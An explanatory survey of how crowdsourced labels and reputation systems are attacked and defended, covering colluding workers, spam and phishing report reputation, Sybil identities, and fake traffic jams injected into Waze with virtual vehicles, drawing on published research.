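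Both methods reward closeness to the consensus, which an attacker can imitate. In the emotion experiment described earlier, the rule for placing malicious workers implies that only one of them joined the ten honest people on each targeted text. If all eleven scores had equal weight, the malicious one would have had to be about 107 points from the honest average to cause the 9.7-point shift. The malicious workers presumably received more than an equal share of the weight.

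The attack program described by Fang and colleagues gives answers close to the majority's on targets where it has little chance of increasing the error. This raises the malicious accounts' weights, and so their influence on the remaining targets. When malicious workers made up 20% of the crowd, both methods of estimating reliability rated them as more reliable than the honest workers. An attacker who always gave the highest honest value did worse, because the methods detected how far those answers were from the rest.

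The study also proposes two defences. The first sorts the scores for an item from lowest to highest, splits them into groups, takes a weighted average within each group, and uses the median of those averages. The emotion experiment used four groups, so the median was the mean of the middle two averages. A single false score at either extreme falls into an outer group and does not affect the result. An attacker with enough accounts can fill the outer group and get false scores into the next one, which does count. On a set of temperature forecasts with 30% malicious sources, the defended system still had a mean squared error of 14.57, which is a root-mean-square error of about 3.8 degrees.

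The second defence calculates how much the results would change without each worker, and removes the workers with the most influence. It reduced the error more than the first defence did, but the comparison favoured it, because it assumes that the operator knows an attack is under way and how many workers are malicious. If the operator overestimates that number, the defence will also remove honest people, perhaps including those who know more than the rest of the crowd. In the tests of both defences, the attacker had optimised the false answers against the undefended methods, so an attacker who knew about the defence might do better.

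### Test questions that workers recognise

Operators can mix in test questions whose answers they already know, instead of relying on agreement between workers. Colluding workers then gain nothing by agreeing with each other, because the operator checks each worker's answers against the known ones. This works only if workers can't tell which questions are tests, but a paid job may have only a hundred of them, far fewer than reCAPTCHA's pool of test words, because an expert has to prepare each answer.

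*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) shows how colluding workers can exploit a small set of test questions. By default, the platform Figure Eight gave each new worker a quiz of ten test questions, then pages of ten questions, one of which was a test. Workers had to keep at least 70% accuracy on the tests. Three people answered each ordinary question, but the platform reused test questions. In a job with 100 test questions, the average one has appeared five times after 50 workers have taken the quiz.

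The researchers designed a browser plug-in that lets workers pool information about the questions they see without sharing their answers. It removes the worker's identity from each question, reduces the text to a short fingerprint and sends that to a shared server. Similar questions have similar fingerprints, so the server can also recognise test questions generated by changing a few numbers. The server counts how often each question has appeared, separates the questions into frequent and infrequent groups, and shows workers how likely each question is to be a test.

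Checco and colleagues simulated the plug-in on the logs of a real job, in which 336 workers classified sentences from political texts. They assumed that every worker used the plug-in, read only the questions it flagged, and guessed on any test question it missed. Average accuracy on the test questions never fell below 70%. When the job had relatively few test questions, or few answers per ordinary question, workers could ignore eight questions out of ten and finish in about a fifth of the time. In a larger job, with 76,183 answers, they could ignore about half the questions.

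The time savings depend heavily on the assumption that everyone colludes. The researchers calculate that if only 10% of workers used the plug-in, it would learn so slowly that those workers would save almost no time.

They also ran a live test in which 244 workers classified product reviews. Some workers had a plug-in that correctly flagged every test question. These workers spent more time on the flagged questions, but their accuracy on the others did not fall, and their average accuracy per page was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% for workers without the plug-in. When the flags were unreliable, workers performed about the same as those with no plug-in. The simulation had assumed that workers would neglect the unflagged questions, but they did not. However, the employer had supplied the plug-in and told workers about it, so they had reason to behave well, and nobody had recruited them to poison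 the labels. A poisoner could use the same flags to decide which questions were safe to answer falsely.

The available countermeasures are expensive or easy to evade. Raising the proportion of test questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add an estimated 54% to the cost of the job. Showing the least-used test questions first made no significant difference in the simulation. Displaying every question as an image, so that the plug-in couldn't read the text, would be a powerful defence but would require major changes to the platform. An operator could also look for people who do well on test questions but disagree with everyone else on the other questions. Colluders could respond by agreeing on a rule, such as always choosing the first option, so that they agree with one another.

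Checco and colleagues regard the plug-in as a threat but also as a possible help to workers. They argue that test questions give employers too much control over workers, who can lose pay and future jobs over a few wrong answers, and that sharing information could reduce this imbalance.

### What theory guarantees

In *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, Karger, Oh and Shah consider an operator who fixes in advance how many workers will see each item and how many items each worker will label, then matches them at random. An algorithm combines the answers by passing messages back and forth between items and workers. Messages from items carry estimates of the true label, and messages from workers carry estimates of the worker's reliability. Karger, Oh and Shah prove that, under certain assumptions, the error rate comes close to the lowest that any method could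 achieve with any assignment. *Optimal Inference in Crowdsourced Classification via Belief Propagation* (2016) cites a proof that such random assignments are also optimal in the worst case.

Both papers assume that each worker has a fixed accuracy and that, given those accuracies, all answers are independent. Their "worst case" therefore excludes strategic attackers. An attacker who answers 95 items correctly and five deliberately wrong does not have a fixed accuracy in this sense, and colluders do not answer independently.

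Jagabathula and colleagues allow for deliberate liars and offer methods to detect them by their unusual patterns of labels. Miao and colleagues argue that disguised workers would escape detection, because these methods classify people who agree with the majority as normal. This is plausible, but they tested the attack only against the Dawid-Skene model.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) gives the strongest guarantee, which allows most of the crowd to be hostile. The task is to find the best items in a large collection, such as the best 10% of a set of essays. A fraction α of the raters, possibly well below half, are reliable. The rest can give any ratings, collude freely and know exactly how the reliable raters behave. The operator assigns items at random and personally rates a small number of them after everyone else has finished, so that the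 hostile raters can't adapt to those ratings.

The method is based on the idea that reliable raters roughly agree on which items are best, and so form one large group with similar preferences. If 20% of raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups of that size. The operator rates a few items and keeps the group whose preferences best match those ratings. In practice, any two raters have hardly any items in common, so the method infers the groups from the whole table of ratings. It also limits every rater to the same number of favourites, so that a spammer who gives half the items top marks doesn't have more influence than an honest rater who praises one in ten.

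The operator's own ratings are essential when reliable raters are a minority. Hostile raters could rate a shuffled list exactly as reliable raters rate the real one, praising item 7 as much as reliable raters praise item 1. The two groups would then look equally consistent, and the operator could not tell from their answers alone which one was honest. The same ambiguity arose with Ana, whose answers fitted an accuracy of 90% or 10% equally well.

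The theorem guarantees, with 99% probability, a selection whose average quality is within ε of the best possible one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the best items make up a fraction β of the collection, the number of ratings each worker has to provide grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\beta\,\alpha^3\,\epsilon^4}$$

and the operator's own ratings in proportion to 1/(βε²), times a logarithm. Neither number depends on the size of the crowd, which is a remarkable result. But for β = 0.1, α = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the first formula gives 12.5 million ratings per worker, multiplied by a constant that the theorem leaves open. Steinhardt and colleagues say that their bound on the workers' ratings is probably not the best possible, so the method may need far fewer in practice. For now, the theorem shows that a hostile majority is not necessarily fatal, without offering a realistic budget.

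The guarantee also covers only the average quality of the selection. In a selection of 1,000 items with ε = 0.1, up to 100 could be worthless instead of perfect and the guarantee would still hold. That may be acceptable to someone building a dataset, but a targeted attack can succeed with only one of those 100 items.

### Workers who answer with a language model

Even this theorem requires the reliable raters to make independent errors. Paid workers can now break that assumption without meaning harm, by pasting questions into a language model and submitting its answers. Workers who use the same model will tend to make the same mistakes, as copies of the same CAPTCHA solver do.

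In the Dawid-Skene model, their agreement counts as evidence of skill. Suppose Ana still answers on her own and is right 90% of the time, but Ben and Carla both copy from one language model that is right 80% of the time and always gives them the same answer. Ana agrees with each of them on 74% of items, and they agree with each other on all of them. With these numbers, the earlier calculation gives Ana a q² of 0.48 × 0.48 / 1, which puts her estimated accuracy at 74%. The estimate for both Ben and Carla is 100%.

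The method has ranked Ana, the best worker, last. Ben and Carla now outvote her whenever they disagree with her, so the final labels are right 80% of the time, which is worse than Ana alone. If Ben and Carla had made errors at the same rate but independently, the three workers' combined labels would have been right 92.8% of the time.

This example is extreme, because two people will not always get the same answer from a model, and some will correct its mistakes. But any shared errors push the estimates in the same direction. Random assignment doesn't help, since the model makes its mistake on an item no matter who receives it. Test questions help only if they include some that the model gets wrong. An operator could put the test questions to popular models first and then look for workers who repeat the models' errors.

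Language models also make an attack easier to disguise. The account that lied about five items had to give 95 honest answers to earn its weight, which used to take work. A model that is good enough at the task can supply those answers, so the attacker only has to write the false ones.

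## Spam and phishing reports and the use of reputation

Most mail services have one button for reporting spam and another for moving a legitimate message out of the spam folder, and each click labels a message. A filter can use these labels to learn what spam looks like, or to recognise one mass mailing and hide the remaining copies. The public also submits web addresses to phishing blocklists, which software uses to warn people about fake bank pages and similar frauds.

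Users report far more messages as spam than as not spam. *Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor, 2009) used a sample of reports from a large e-mail provider whose users reported about 1.5 million messages a day as spam and only about 30,000 as not spam. Spammers mostly want to submit false "not spam" reports, and a thousand of those in a day would make up about 3% of all "not spam" reports, while a thousand false "spam" reports would make up less than 0.1% of all "spam" reports.

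The usual defence is to weight each person's reports by their reputation. A mail filter usually has to act while a mailing is still going out, so it adjusts these weights as reports arrive, whereas the Dawid-Skene model works from a whole table of answers.

### PhishTank and its busiest voters

PhishTank is a public list of phishing sites. Anyone can submit a suspicious web address, and registered users vote on whether it is phishing. They can't see the tally until they have voted, which discourages copying. Moore and Clayton's *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites* examined 200,908 submissions from February to September 2007, when 3,798 people took part and cast 881,511 votes, an average of 232 each.

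Hardly anyone was close to the average. PhishTank's 25 moderators, many of them recruited from its most active voters, cast 74% of all votes. Among users with at least 30 votes, the share who cast more than x votes roughly followed a power law:

$$P(\text{votes} > x) = \left(\frac{x}{30}\right)^{-0.646}$$

By this formula, 23% of them cast more than 300 votes, 5% more than 3,000 and about 1% more than 30,000.

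A majority vote protects a system when many people each contribute a little. If one person votes on nearly everything, that person's mistakes or lies affect nearly every result. Moore and Clayton doubt that phishers are organised enough to bribe a moderator, and worry more about a very active user leaving. But because some honest users vote many thousands of times, PhishTank can't treat a huge number of votes as suspicious, which makes it easier for attackers to go unnoticed.

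Inexperienced users made more mistakes. Voters rejected 44% of the addresses from people who submitted only one, compared with 1.2% from the most active submitters. PhishTank did not publish who voted which way, so Moore and Clayton used split votes as a rough sign of error. Users with fewer than 100 votes were involved in a split 14% of the time, and the most active voters 3.7% of the time. Voters also made mistakes collectively, and Moore and Clayton found 42 decisions that PhishTank later reversed, 12 of which had been unanimous. In 39 of the 42, voters had wrongly labelled a site as phishing, and eBay's main address was among those mislabelled.

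The errors also clustered. One group of 161 users cast most of their votes on submissions that split the voters. These users voted on the same submissions as one another 413 times, when random choice would have produced about five overlaps. Moore and Clayton think that the same pages probably fooled honest people, although they can't rule out one person with several accounts. Part of the excess comes from how they defined the group. Only about 3% of submissions had split votes, so people who mostly vote on those will often overlap. By a rough calculation, that could raise the overlap by a factor of 8 to 33, but the observed factor was nearly 90. An operator who treated shared errors as proof of collusion would accuse many honest users.

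### Why simple rules fail

A phisher might vote to clear their own sites, or try to discredit PhishTank by submitting legitimate sites and voting that they are phishing. Moore and Clayton considered several rules to prevent these attacks and found a way to evade each one.

A limit on votes per account would restrict the best contributors, and an attacker could get around it by opening more accounts. PhishTank told the researchers that it required a record of correct votes before it gave a user's opinion weight. But 97% of submissions were phishing, so an account that voted "phishing" every time would be right 97% of the time without opening a page. Attackers could be right even more often by voting only on addresses from one prolific gang, known as "rock-phish". Its addresses made up 60% of submissions and followed such a fixed pattern that a script could recognise them.

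The Dawid-Skene model would catch an account that calls everything phishing, because it tracks accuracy on phishing and legitimate sites separately. Such an account also calls every legitimate site phishing, so its "phishing" vote has a weight of log(1/1), or zero. An account that votes only on the gang's addresses is harder to assess, since it has no record on legitimate sites.

Punishing users for errors could exclude useful contributors and still miss attackers. The user with the most invalid submissions (578) was an anti-phishing organisation that had also submitted the most addresses overall. Banning everyone with an error rate above 5% would have excluded 44% of submitters and lost 5% of the phishing addresses. Attackers could stay under the limit by padding their records with easy votes. Moore and Clayton suggest that PhishTank should perhaps count only its moderators' votes when it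 suspects an attack. This would lose relatively few votes, but PhishTank would temporarily stop being a crowdsourced system.

### How Cloudmark's reporters earn trust

In 1998 the programmer Vipul Ved Prakash released Vipul's Razor, an open-source filter in which the first recipients of a mass mailing warn everyone else. He later co-founded Cloudmark, a company that developed the idea commercially. Prakash and O’Donnell, in *Fighting Spam with Reputation Systems*, described the design in 2005, and Cloudmark's *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam*, a longer white paper, explains how trust changes:

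1. A recipient reports a message as spam. Software reduces the message to a fingerprint of 14 to 20 bytes, designed so that slightly altered copies produce the same fingerprint, and sends it to a server.
2. The system calculates its confidence that the fingerprint belongs to spam. "Spam" reports raise the confidence and "not spam" reports lower it, and the effect depends on how much trust each reporter has.
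3. If the confidence crosses a threshold, the fingerprint enters a catalogue, and the filter hides matching messages for everyone. If trusted people then report "not spam", the confidence can fall back below the threshold and the fingerprint leaves the catalogue.
4. One of the first people to report the spam gains a little trust. Anyone who contradicts the trusted majority loses trust, and the penalty is larger than the reward.

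New reporters start with no trust. They can gain it only by agreeing with people who already have it, so Cloudmark had to choose the first trusted reporters by hand. Even trusted reporters disagreed about some newsletters, because some recipients wanted them and others did not. Cloudmark marks these newsletters as contested and uses other criteria to classify them.

The white paper argues that a spammer would have to report other people's spam honestly for a long time to gain trusted status. If the spammer then lied, one or a few trusted accounts could do only "negligible" damage before they lost that status for disagreeing with the majority. This is the vendor's own claim, and the white paper gives no measurements to support it.

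### Earning trust and spending it

Zheleva and colleagues published explicit formulas for a similar system, which make it possible to work out what a dishonest account could achieve. Trust T runs from 0 to 1. A useful report raises it to T + α(1 − T), and a "not spam" report on a message that the system considers spam cuts it to (1 − β)T. An account can earn at most one reward per period, such as a day, but it can receive any number of penalties. After n rewards in a row, a new account has a trust of

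$$1-(1-\alpha)^n$$

Under the strict settings in one of the simulations (α = 0.1 and β = 0.9), an account needs 22 rewards to reach a trust of 0.9, the level at which it counts.

Suppose a filter adds up the trust of people who report "spam", subtracts the trust of people who report "not spam", and blocks a mailing when the total reaches 2. Three honest reporters with a trust of 0.9 each bring the total to 2.7. The attacker's account, which also has a trust of 0.9 after 22 days of good behavior, then reports "not spam" and lowers the total to 1.8. The mailing continues until one more trusted person reports it as spam, and the attacker's trust then falls to 0.09. A single account can therefore delay the block only briefly, as Cloudmark claimed.

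But the account can recover its position with another 21 rewards, so an attacker rotating about 22 accounts could submit one fully trusted false report every day indefinitely. The rewards may also be easy to earn, because, as Zheleva and colleagues point out, spammers know when their own mailings go out and can be the first to report them. They suggest rewarding a random selection of early reporters instead of the first, which makes this tactic less reliable.

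False "spam" reports can do more lasting harm. In one test by Zheleva and colleagues, the system trusted 34,803 users and marked a mailing as spam when the reporters' combined trust exceeded 0.2% of that number, or about 70. An attacker with 78 accounts, each with a trust of 0.9, could therefore get a legitimate newsletter blocked. Subscribers who then clicked "not spam" would contradict the system's verdict, and with β = 0.9 each click would reduce their trust by 90%, while the attacker's accounts would lose none. The researchers propose to limit this by penalising disagreement only for a certain time after the system has identified a mailing as spam.

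They also simulated 1,000 users, of whom 15% were malicious. With the strict settings, no malicious users remained in the trusted group, but only 78% of honest users qualified for it. With a faster reward and a milder penalty (α = 0.5, β = 0.1), every honest user qualified, but 14% of the trusted group was malicious. The malicious users in these runs were much more likely to submit false reports than true ones. When the researchers made them lie less often, some entered the trusted group even under the strict settings, though they made up less than 20% of it as long as they were a small share of all users.

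### Mass reports of "not spam"

Spammers have also avoided the wait to build a reputation by using other people's accounts. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large web mail provider. They found that spammers used bots to control compromised accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam, so that the computers sending it could keep doing so for longer. Their detection method, which looks for clusters of accounts, flagged 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. A stolen account may have years of honest reports from its real owner, so a reputation system that relies on this history will treat the spammer's votes as reliable.

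Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to shift what Gmail's filter classified as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not give the number of reports or say whether any attempt changed the filter.

He recommends that operators limit how much of the training data can come from a small group of users or internet addresses. This limit would contain a few very active accounts but do little against a million stolen accounts that each vote once or twice. He also suggests running each new filter alongside the old one on the same mail, and releasing it only if it correctly classifies a fixed set of known examples. These checks apply to the filter, so they could work even if every reporter looked trustworthy,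 although the comparison might miss a gradual drift. Gmail also combines several classifiers with a reputation system, so an attacker has to defeat more than one of them.

Checking reporters' reputations doesn't prevent poisoning when the reports are honest. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, an open-source filter, useless. The attacker sends e-mails full of ordinary words, which recipients correctly mark as spam. The filter then learns to associate those words with spam and starts hiding legitimate mail. A narrower version of the attack stops a victim from receiving one particular message.

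### Returning under a new name

In the worked example, an account caught lying needed 21 rewards to regain a trust of 0.9, while a new account needed 22. Switching to a new account would therefore delay the attacker by only one day. If new accounts are free, no penalty can leave a liar worse off than a newcomer. If the filter started newcomers at a trust of 0.5 to encourage new users, every caught liar would open another account.

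*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analysed this problem with game theory. In each round of the model, strangers meet in pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see how a player has acted under their current name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

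Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", which means that they cooperate even though established players sometimes cheat them. Players then have a reason to keep a good name, because changing it would mean paying again. The dues are wasteful, however, since a pair in which one cheats the other earns 1 point in total instead of 2. If a share r of players leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the average payoff is about

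$$1-\frac{r}{2-r}$$

compared with 1 if everyone cooperated. When a tenth of the players change each round, this comes to 0.947, a loss of about 5%.

A more lenient rule would be to distrust newcomers only if somebody misbehaved in the previous round. In a large population, though, somebody almost always makes a mistake or cheats out of malice, so newcomers would still almost always face distrust. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does substantially better than dues when the population is large and there is a small but persistent rate of error.

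A spam filter that relies on reputation ignores a newcomer's correct reports until the newcomer has earned trust. The newcomer may not notice, but other people receive spam that the filter could have stopped. Honest people also wait longer for trust than attackers do, because they report less often. Zheleva and colleagues followed 2,715 reliable reporters for a month and found that few reported daily or almost daily. If trust requires 22 rewards, an ordinary user could take many months to earn it, while a script that reports every day might need only three weeks.

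Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives. The first is an entry fee, which discourages people from changing names. However, a fee high enough to deter rich users would exclude poorer ones, and a successful spammer can presumably afford more than a casual user. The second is an intermediary that gives each person one permanent pseudonym per community. The intermediary can certify the pseudonym without learning which one the person received by using a cryptographic technique called a blind signature. This keeps identities private and makes it hard to escape a bad reputation, but somebody has to verify that each applicant is a different person.

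### Fake accounts that vouch for each other

Some reputation systems calculate each member's standing from the network of endorsements among members. An attacker can then create fake accounts that endorse each other. In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman asked which rules for calculating standing can resist this.

No useful reputation rule can resist manipulation by fake accounts if it is symmetric, meaning that it depends only on the pattern of endorsements and gives no member special status in advance. An attacker can copy the entire network with fake accounts, including a counterpart of its most respected member. Because the copy has the same pattern as the original, a symmetric rule must give that counterpart the same reputation as the real person.

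An asymmetric rule can avoid this problem by starting from a member whom the operator already trusts. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which such rules resist fake accounts. One example gives each endorsement a limited capacity and measures how much trust can flow from the chosen member to each account. If real members have given the attacker endorsements worth 0.3 in total, none of the attacker's fake accounts can receive more than 0.3, however much they endorse each other. Cloudmark's hand-picked reporters provided a similar starting point.

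The guarantee applies to each account separately. A hundred fake accounts could each score 0.3, because the rule calculates the flow to each one as if the others did not exist. A spam filter that added up their trust would get a total of 30. To prevent this, the filter would have to calculate a single flow shared by all the accounts.

### The influence limiter

*The Influence Limiter* (2007), by Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami, describes a method that rewards contributors for improving a prediction, whereas Cloudmark rewards them for agreeing with trusted people. Resnick and Sami designed the method for recommender systems, which predict what a person will like, but it also works for predicting whether a recipient will consider a message spam.

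Each account starts with a small reputation R. When it submits a report, the underlying system proposes a new prediction, and the limiter moves only a fraction R of the way towards it, or the whole way once R reaches 1. After the recipient has given a verdict on the message, the limiter compares the squared errors of the old and proposed predictions. While R is below 1, it changes by

$$R \times (\text{error of old prediction} - \text{error of proposed prediction})$$

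Suppose a filter estimates that a message is 90% likely to be spam, and a "not spam" report from an account with R = 0.01 would change this to 10%. The limiter lowers the estimate only to 89.2%. If the message turns out to be spam, the old estimate had a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01 and the proposed one 0.9² = 0.81. The difference is 0.8, so the account's R falls by 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, to 0.002.

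An account loses at least as much reputation as the harm it causes, measured in squared error, and gains no more than the benefit it provides. Its reputation cannot fall below zero, so over its lifetime it can do at most 0.01 more harm than good, even if it behaves well for a year and then turns malicious. A thousand such accounts can do at most 10 units of net harm in total.

The limiter also discards information from honest raters. If each report from an honest newcomer would correctly raise a prediction from 50% to 90%, the squared error would fall from 0.25 to 0.01. R would then grow by 24% each time, and the newcomer would need 22 reports to get from 0.01 to full influence. Limiting a thousand fake accounts to a total of 0.01 units of net harm would require starting each account at 0.00001, and the honest newcomer would then need 54 reports. In a follow-up paper in 2008, Resnick and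 Sami proved that any system that limits the damage from fake accounts must discard useful information from every genuine rater, and that the amount grows at least with the logarithm of the number of fake accounts.

The limiter would also stop the blind voters who could easily build a record on PhishTank. If the system already predicts a 97% chance that each submission is phishing, an account that always votes "phishing" adds no information. If those votes raised the prediction to 99%, they would make it slightly worse on average, and the account would lose reputation.

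But the guarantee covers the total harm and benefit over all messages, and some messages matter more than others. An account whose reputation climbs from 0.01 to 1 has reduced the total squared error by at least 0.99. It can then change the prediction for one phishing e-mail from 90% spam to 10%, which adds 0.8 to the error, and remain well within the limit. The filter is still more accurate overall than it would have been without the account, but the victim receives the phishing e-mail.

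## Traffic reports and fake drivers

A traffic map has to use data from strangers almost at once, because a jam may clear within half an hour, so navigation apps accept data from nearly any phone. The operator of a mail filter, by contrast, can wait weeks before trusting new reporters. In traffic data, the label is the current speed of a stretch of road, and the contributor is a phone that the operator assumes is in a car.

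### From a phone to a route

Drivers supply most of the data automatically. While Google Maps or Waze is open, the phone sends its position to a server, which calculates the phone's speed. Google's *The bright side of sitting in traffic* (2009) presented this as a way for a driver in slow traffic to warn everyone behind. eWeek quotes a product manager explaining that Google combined the speeds of thousands of phones around a city.

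Drivers can also report an accident, a closed road, a hazard or a police car by hand. On Waze, which Google bought in 2013, the report appears on the maps of drivers heading towards the spot. They can thank the reporter or mark the report "not there".

Lau (2020), in *Google Maps 101*, explains how Google turns such data into directions:

1. The phones' positions give the current speed on each road.
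2. A machine-learning model combines that speed with the road's history to predict traffic later in the journey. Cars on the 280 freeway in Northern California, for example, typically do 65 mph between 6 and 7 a.m. but only 15 to 20 mph in the late afternoon.
3. The app picks a route using these predictions, along with incident reports and official data on closures and tolls. If it predicts heavy traffic ahead during the trip, it looks for an alternative.

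According to Google's developer documentation, short routes depend largely on live data. The distant parts of long routes depend more on historical data, as do roads where few phones supply live data.

A false speed matters only if it changes which route looks fastest. A five-mile road takes 5 minutes at 60 mph and 20 minutes at 15 mph. If a detour takes 12 minutes, an attacker who lowers the estimated speed to 15 mph will divert drivers. Lowering it to 30 mph would not, because the road would still appear to take only 10 minutes.

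### False jams made in software

Two research groups created false jams on Waze with virtual vehicles, which are programs that look to the server like phones in moving cars. In *Exploiting Social Navigation*, Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues used 15 of them on the campus of the Technion, a university in Haifa. Virtual vehicles that stood still had no effect, perhaps because Waze treated them as cars that had not set off yet. Slow ones also had no effect at first, because traffic on the campus is always slow and Waze seemed to compare current speeds with earlier ones. The group first had to make the road look faster than it was so that a slowdown would register as a jam.

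Waze then recommended a 1.6 km route across the campus instead of the 1.5 km one. The jam stayed on the map for about 20 minutes after the virtual vehicles stopped. The group had varied the vehicles' behaviour to make it look human, but the attack also worked without this. According to Atherton's *Israeli Students Spoof Waze App With Fake Traffic Jam*, the students' advisers explained the attack to Waze.

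In *Ghost Riders*, Wang, Wang and colleagues measured how many virtual vehicles it takes to create a false traffic jam on Waze. They tested on empty roads in rural Texas, usually between 3 and 5 a.m., and stopped if a real Waze user came near. One slow virtual vehicle was enough. Waze showed congestion when its speed fell below 40 mph on a highway with a 65 mph limit, and below 15 mph on a residential street with a 25 mph limit. One vehicle was also enough on 18 other roads in five US states and British Columbia.

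On a busy road, honest drivers would contradict the attacker. To find out how Waze combines conflicting data, the team sent groups of slow and fast virtual vehicles past the same point and compared the displayed speeds. Waze was not using a plain average. The results fitted a formula that favours the larger group. If the smaller group makes up a share m of the vehicles, the formula simplifies to

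$$S = (1-m^2)\,S_{\text{majority}} + m^2\,S_{\text{minority}}$$

In an example with five cars on a highway, honest drivers report 65 mph and fake ones report 15 mph. With two fake cars (m = 0.4), the map shows 57 mph, well above the threshold for a jam. With three, honest drivers are the minority and the map shows 23 mph.

This rule resists a minority of attackers better than an average does. If two of the five cars crawled at 1 mph, a plain average would fall to 39.4 mph and the highway would appear jammed, but the formula gives about 55 mph. Once attackers have a majority, the rule helps them instead, because three cars out of five get 84% of the weight.

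An attacker can easily outnumber real drivers when each of the attacker's vehicles is a program. The team ran 1,000 virtual vehicles on one server, using 2% of its processor, and drove them slowly along a highway for an hour. The jam appeared after five minutes and lasted for the rest of the test, although all the data came from a single internet address. In a smaller test, three slow virtual vehicles repeatedly drove through an area while two fast ones simulated honest drivers, and the jam lasted the full 50 minutes. A false jam disappeared 25 to 30 minutes after new data stopped arriving, or within two to five minutes if the measured speed returned to normal.

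False events took even less effort. A single virtual vehicle could report an accident or a road closure anywhere, and the report stayed on the map for about 30 minutes. Two "not there" responses in a row removed it, although other fake accounts could keep it there by confirming it. False events on Waze, unlike false congestion, also appeared on Google Maps about two minutes later, without any verification.

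Neither group counted how many real drivers changed their route. Wang and colleagues deliberately avoided real drivers, and even their "honest" cars were virtual. Their results are good evidence of how Waze combined speeds, but they don't show how long a false jam would last on a busy road.

### Residents who wanted quieter streets

Some residents have tried to poison these maps by hand. Android Authority's *Residents put up fake reports on Waze to divert traffic* (2014) said that people in Los Angeles County were reporting false accidents because Waze was sending drivers off the 405 freeway and past their homes. The evidence is thin. Gizmodo's *Is It Really Possible To Trick Waze* traced the story to the celebrity news site TMZ and could not find a resident who would confirm it. WGBH's *The Road Less Traveled* (2016) also mentions users who reported false crashes to keep drivers off their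 streets.

A better-documented case comes from Takoma Park, Maryland, where traffic on Timothy Connor's street rose by several hundred cars an hour during months of nearby roadworks. The Daily Herald's *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze are at war, again* describes how he falsely reported a wreck, a speed trap or some other blockage there every rush hour. "It didn't do much," he said, and within two weeks his reports no longer appeared on the map.

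One reason may be that obstacle reports did not change the routes Waze recommended, as Ben Sinai and colleagues found in their Technion experiments. Even reporting a "traffic jam" only put a notice on the map, though drivers who saw it might choose another road themselves. The group did not test false road closures because the risk to real users was too great.

Julie Mossler, a Waze spokeswoman, gave other reasons. She told Gizmodo that most of Waze's data comes from people who simply drive with the app open, that the system gives more weight to long-standing users, and that it ignores phones that are not moving with the traffic. If ten homeowners reported an incident, she said, the next ten drivers to pass would negate it. Geoawesomeness' *Local community in LA use Waze to report fake traffic jams* quotes her as saying 50, so neither number is likely to be an exact threshold.

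### Drivers who could disprove a jam

Mossler's argument suggests that traffic maps have a defence few other crowdsourced systems have. Someone who drives at 60 mph along a supposedly jammed road disproves the jam and supplies the correct speed without trying to. Attackers also have to keep sending false reports, because the map soon discards old data. But the operator has little time to investigate, since looking at a road at 9:00 can't settle whether it was jammed at 8:10.

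The first few minutes of the attack are the hardest, because once a false jam appears, the app diverts drivers who could disprove it. Suppose 30 honest app users drive along a highway every ten minutes. Under the formula for Waze, an attacker needs at least 31 slow virtual vehicles in that time to create a jam. If the app then diverts 80% of the honest users, only six remain, and seven virtual vehicles can keep the jam going.

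This effect is limited because some drivers ignore the app and others need the road because they live or work on it. The diverted cars also slow down the detour. Once the detour takes as long as the false travel time on the original road, the app stops diverting drivers, and more honest drivers stay on the road. The larger the false delay, the more cars the app could divert before this happened.

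### Why fake identities are hard to rule out

Any rule that favours the majority depends on each vehicle being a separate contributor. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur argued that this is practically impossible to guarantee in a large network without a central authority. He considered a computer whose only information about other participants comes from the messages they send. Without a trusted authority to certify that each participant has one identity, the computer can test identities itself or rely on others to vouch for them.

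A direct test might be a puzzle that requires a lot of computing. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to solve, so an attacker with 1,000 times as much computing power can pass as 1,000 participants. The computer giving the test also has to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can use one machine to solve puzzles one after another under any number of names.

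Vouching has a similar weakness. If q members must vouch for a newcomer, an attacker who controls q accepted identities can admit any number of others. Even a weak attacker can exploit vouching if honest members test newcomers at different times. With 10,000 honest members and q = 100, the attacker can present a different name to each group of 100 and gain 100 accepted identities.

Douceur concludes that a system without a central authority can prevent fake identities only under unrealistic conditions, such as nearly equal resources for everyone and simultaneous tests across the whole network. Waze has a central operator, but it doesn't know who is behind each account. It can rely on phone companies as an outside authority by asking for a phone number. Waze introduced text-message verification in 2016, but Wang and colleagues got past it with temporary numbers.

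Waze made other changes after the team's warnings, mostly to protect privacy, because virtual vehicles could also follow real users. From October 2015, the app sent positions only while the user was driving, which cut location data nearly tenfold. Waze later encoded the app's messages to make them harder to imitate, but the researchers decoded them within a day.

### Records that two phones have met

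Wang and colleagues proposed to identify virtual vehicles by what they cannot do, which is meet a real car. Their method has four steps:

1. When two phones report positions within about 80 metres of each other, the server tells one of them to broadcast a WiFi signal with a random name. The other has to send that name back. In tests at about 65 mph, phones less than 80 metres apart picked up the signal 98% of the time. Beyond 140 metres, they did so less than 10% of the time.
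2. The server records that the two accounts were once physically close. Together, these records form a *proximity graph*, a network in which each account is a point and each pair that has met is joined by a link. Repeated meetings make a link stronger.
3. A virtual vehicle has no radio and cannot hear an honest driver's phone. The attacker can invent meetings between virtual vehicles, but needs a real phone on the road to meet honest drivers. Every path from honest drivers to virtual vehicles therefore runs through the attacker's real phones.
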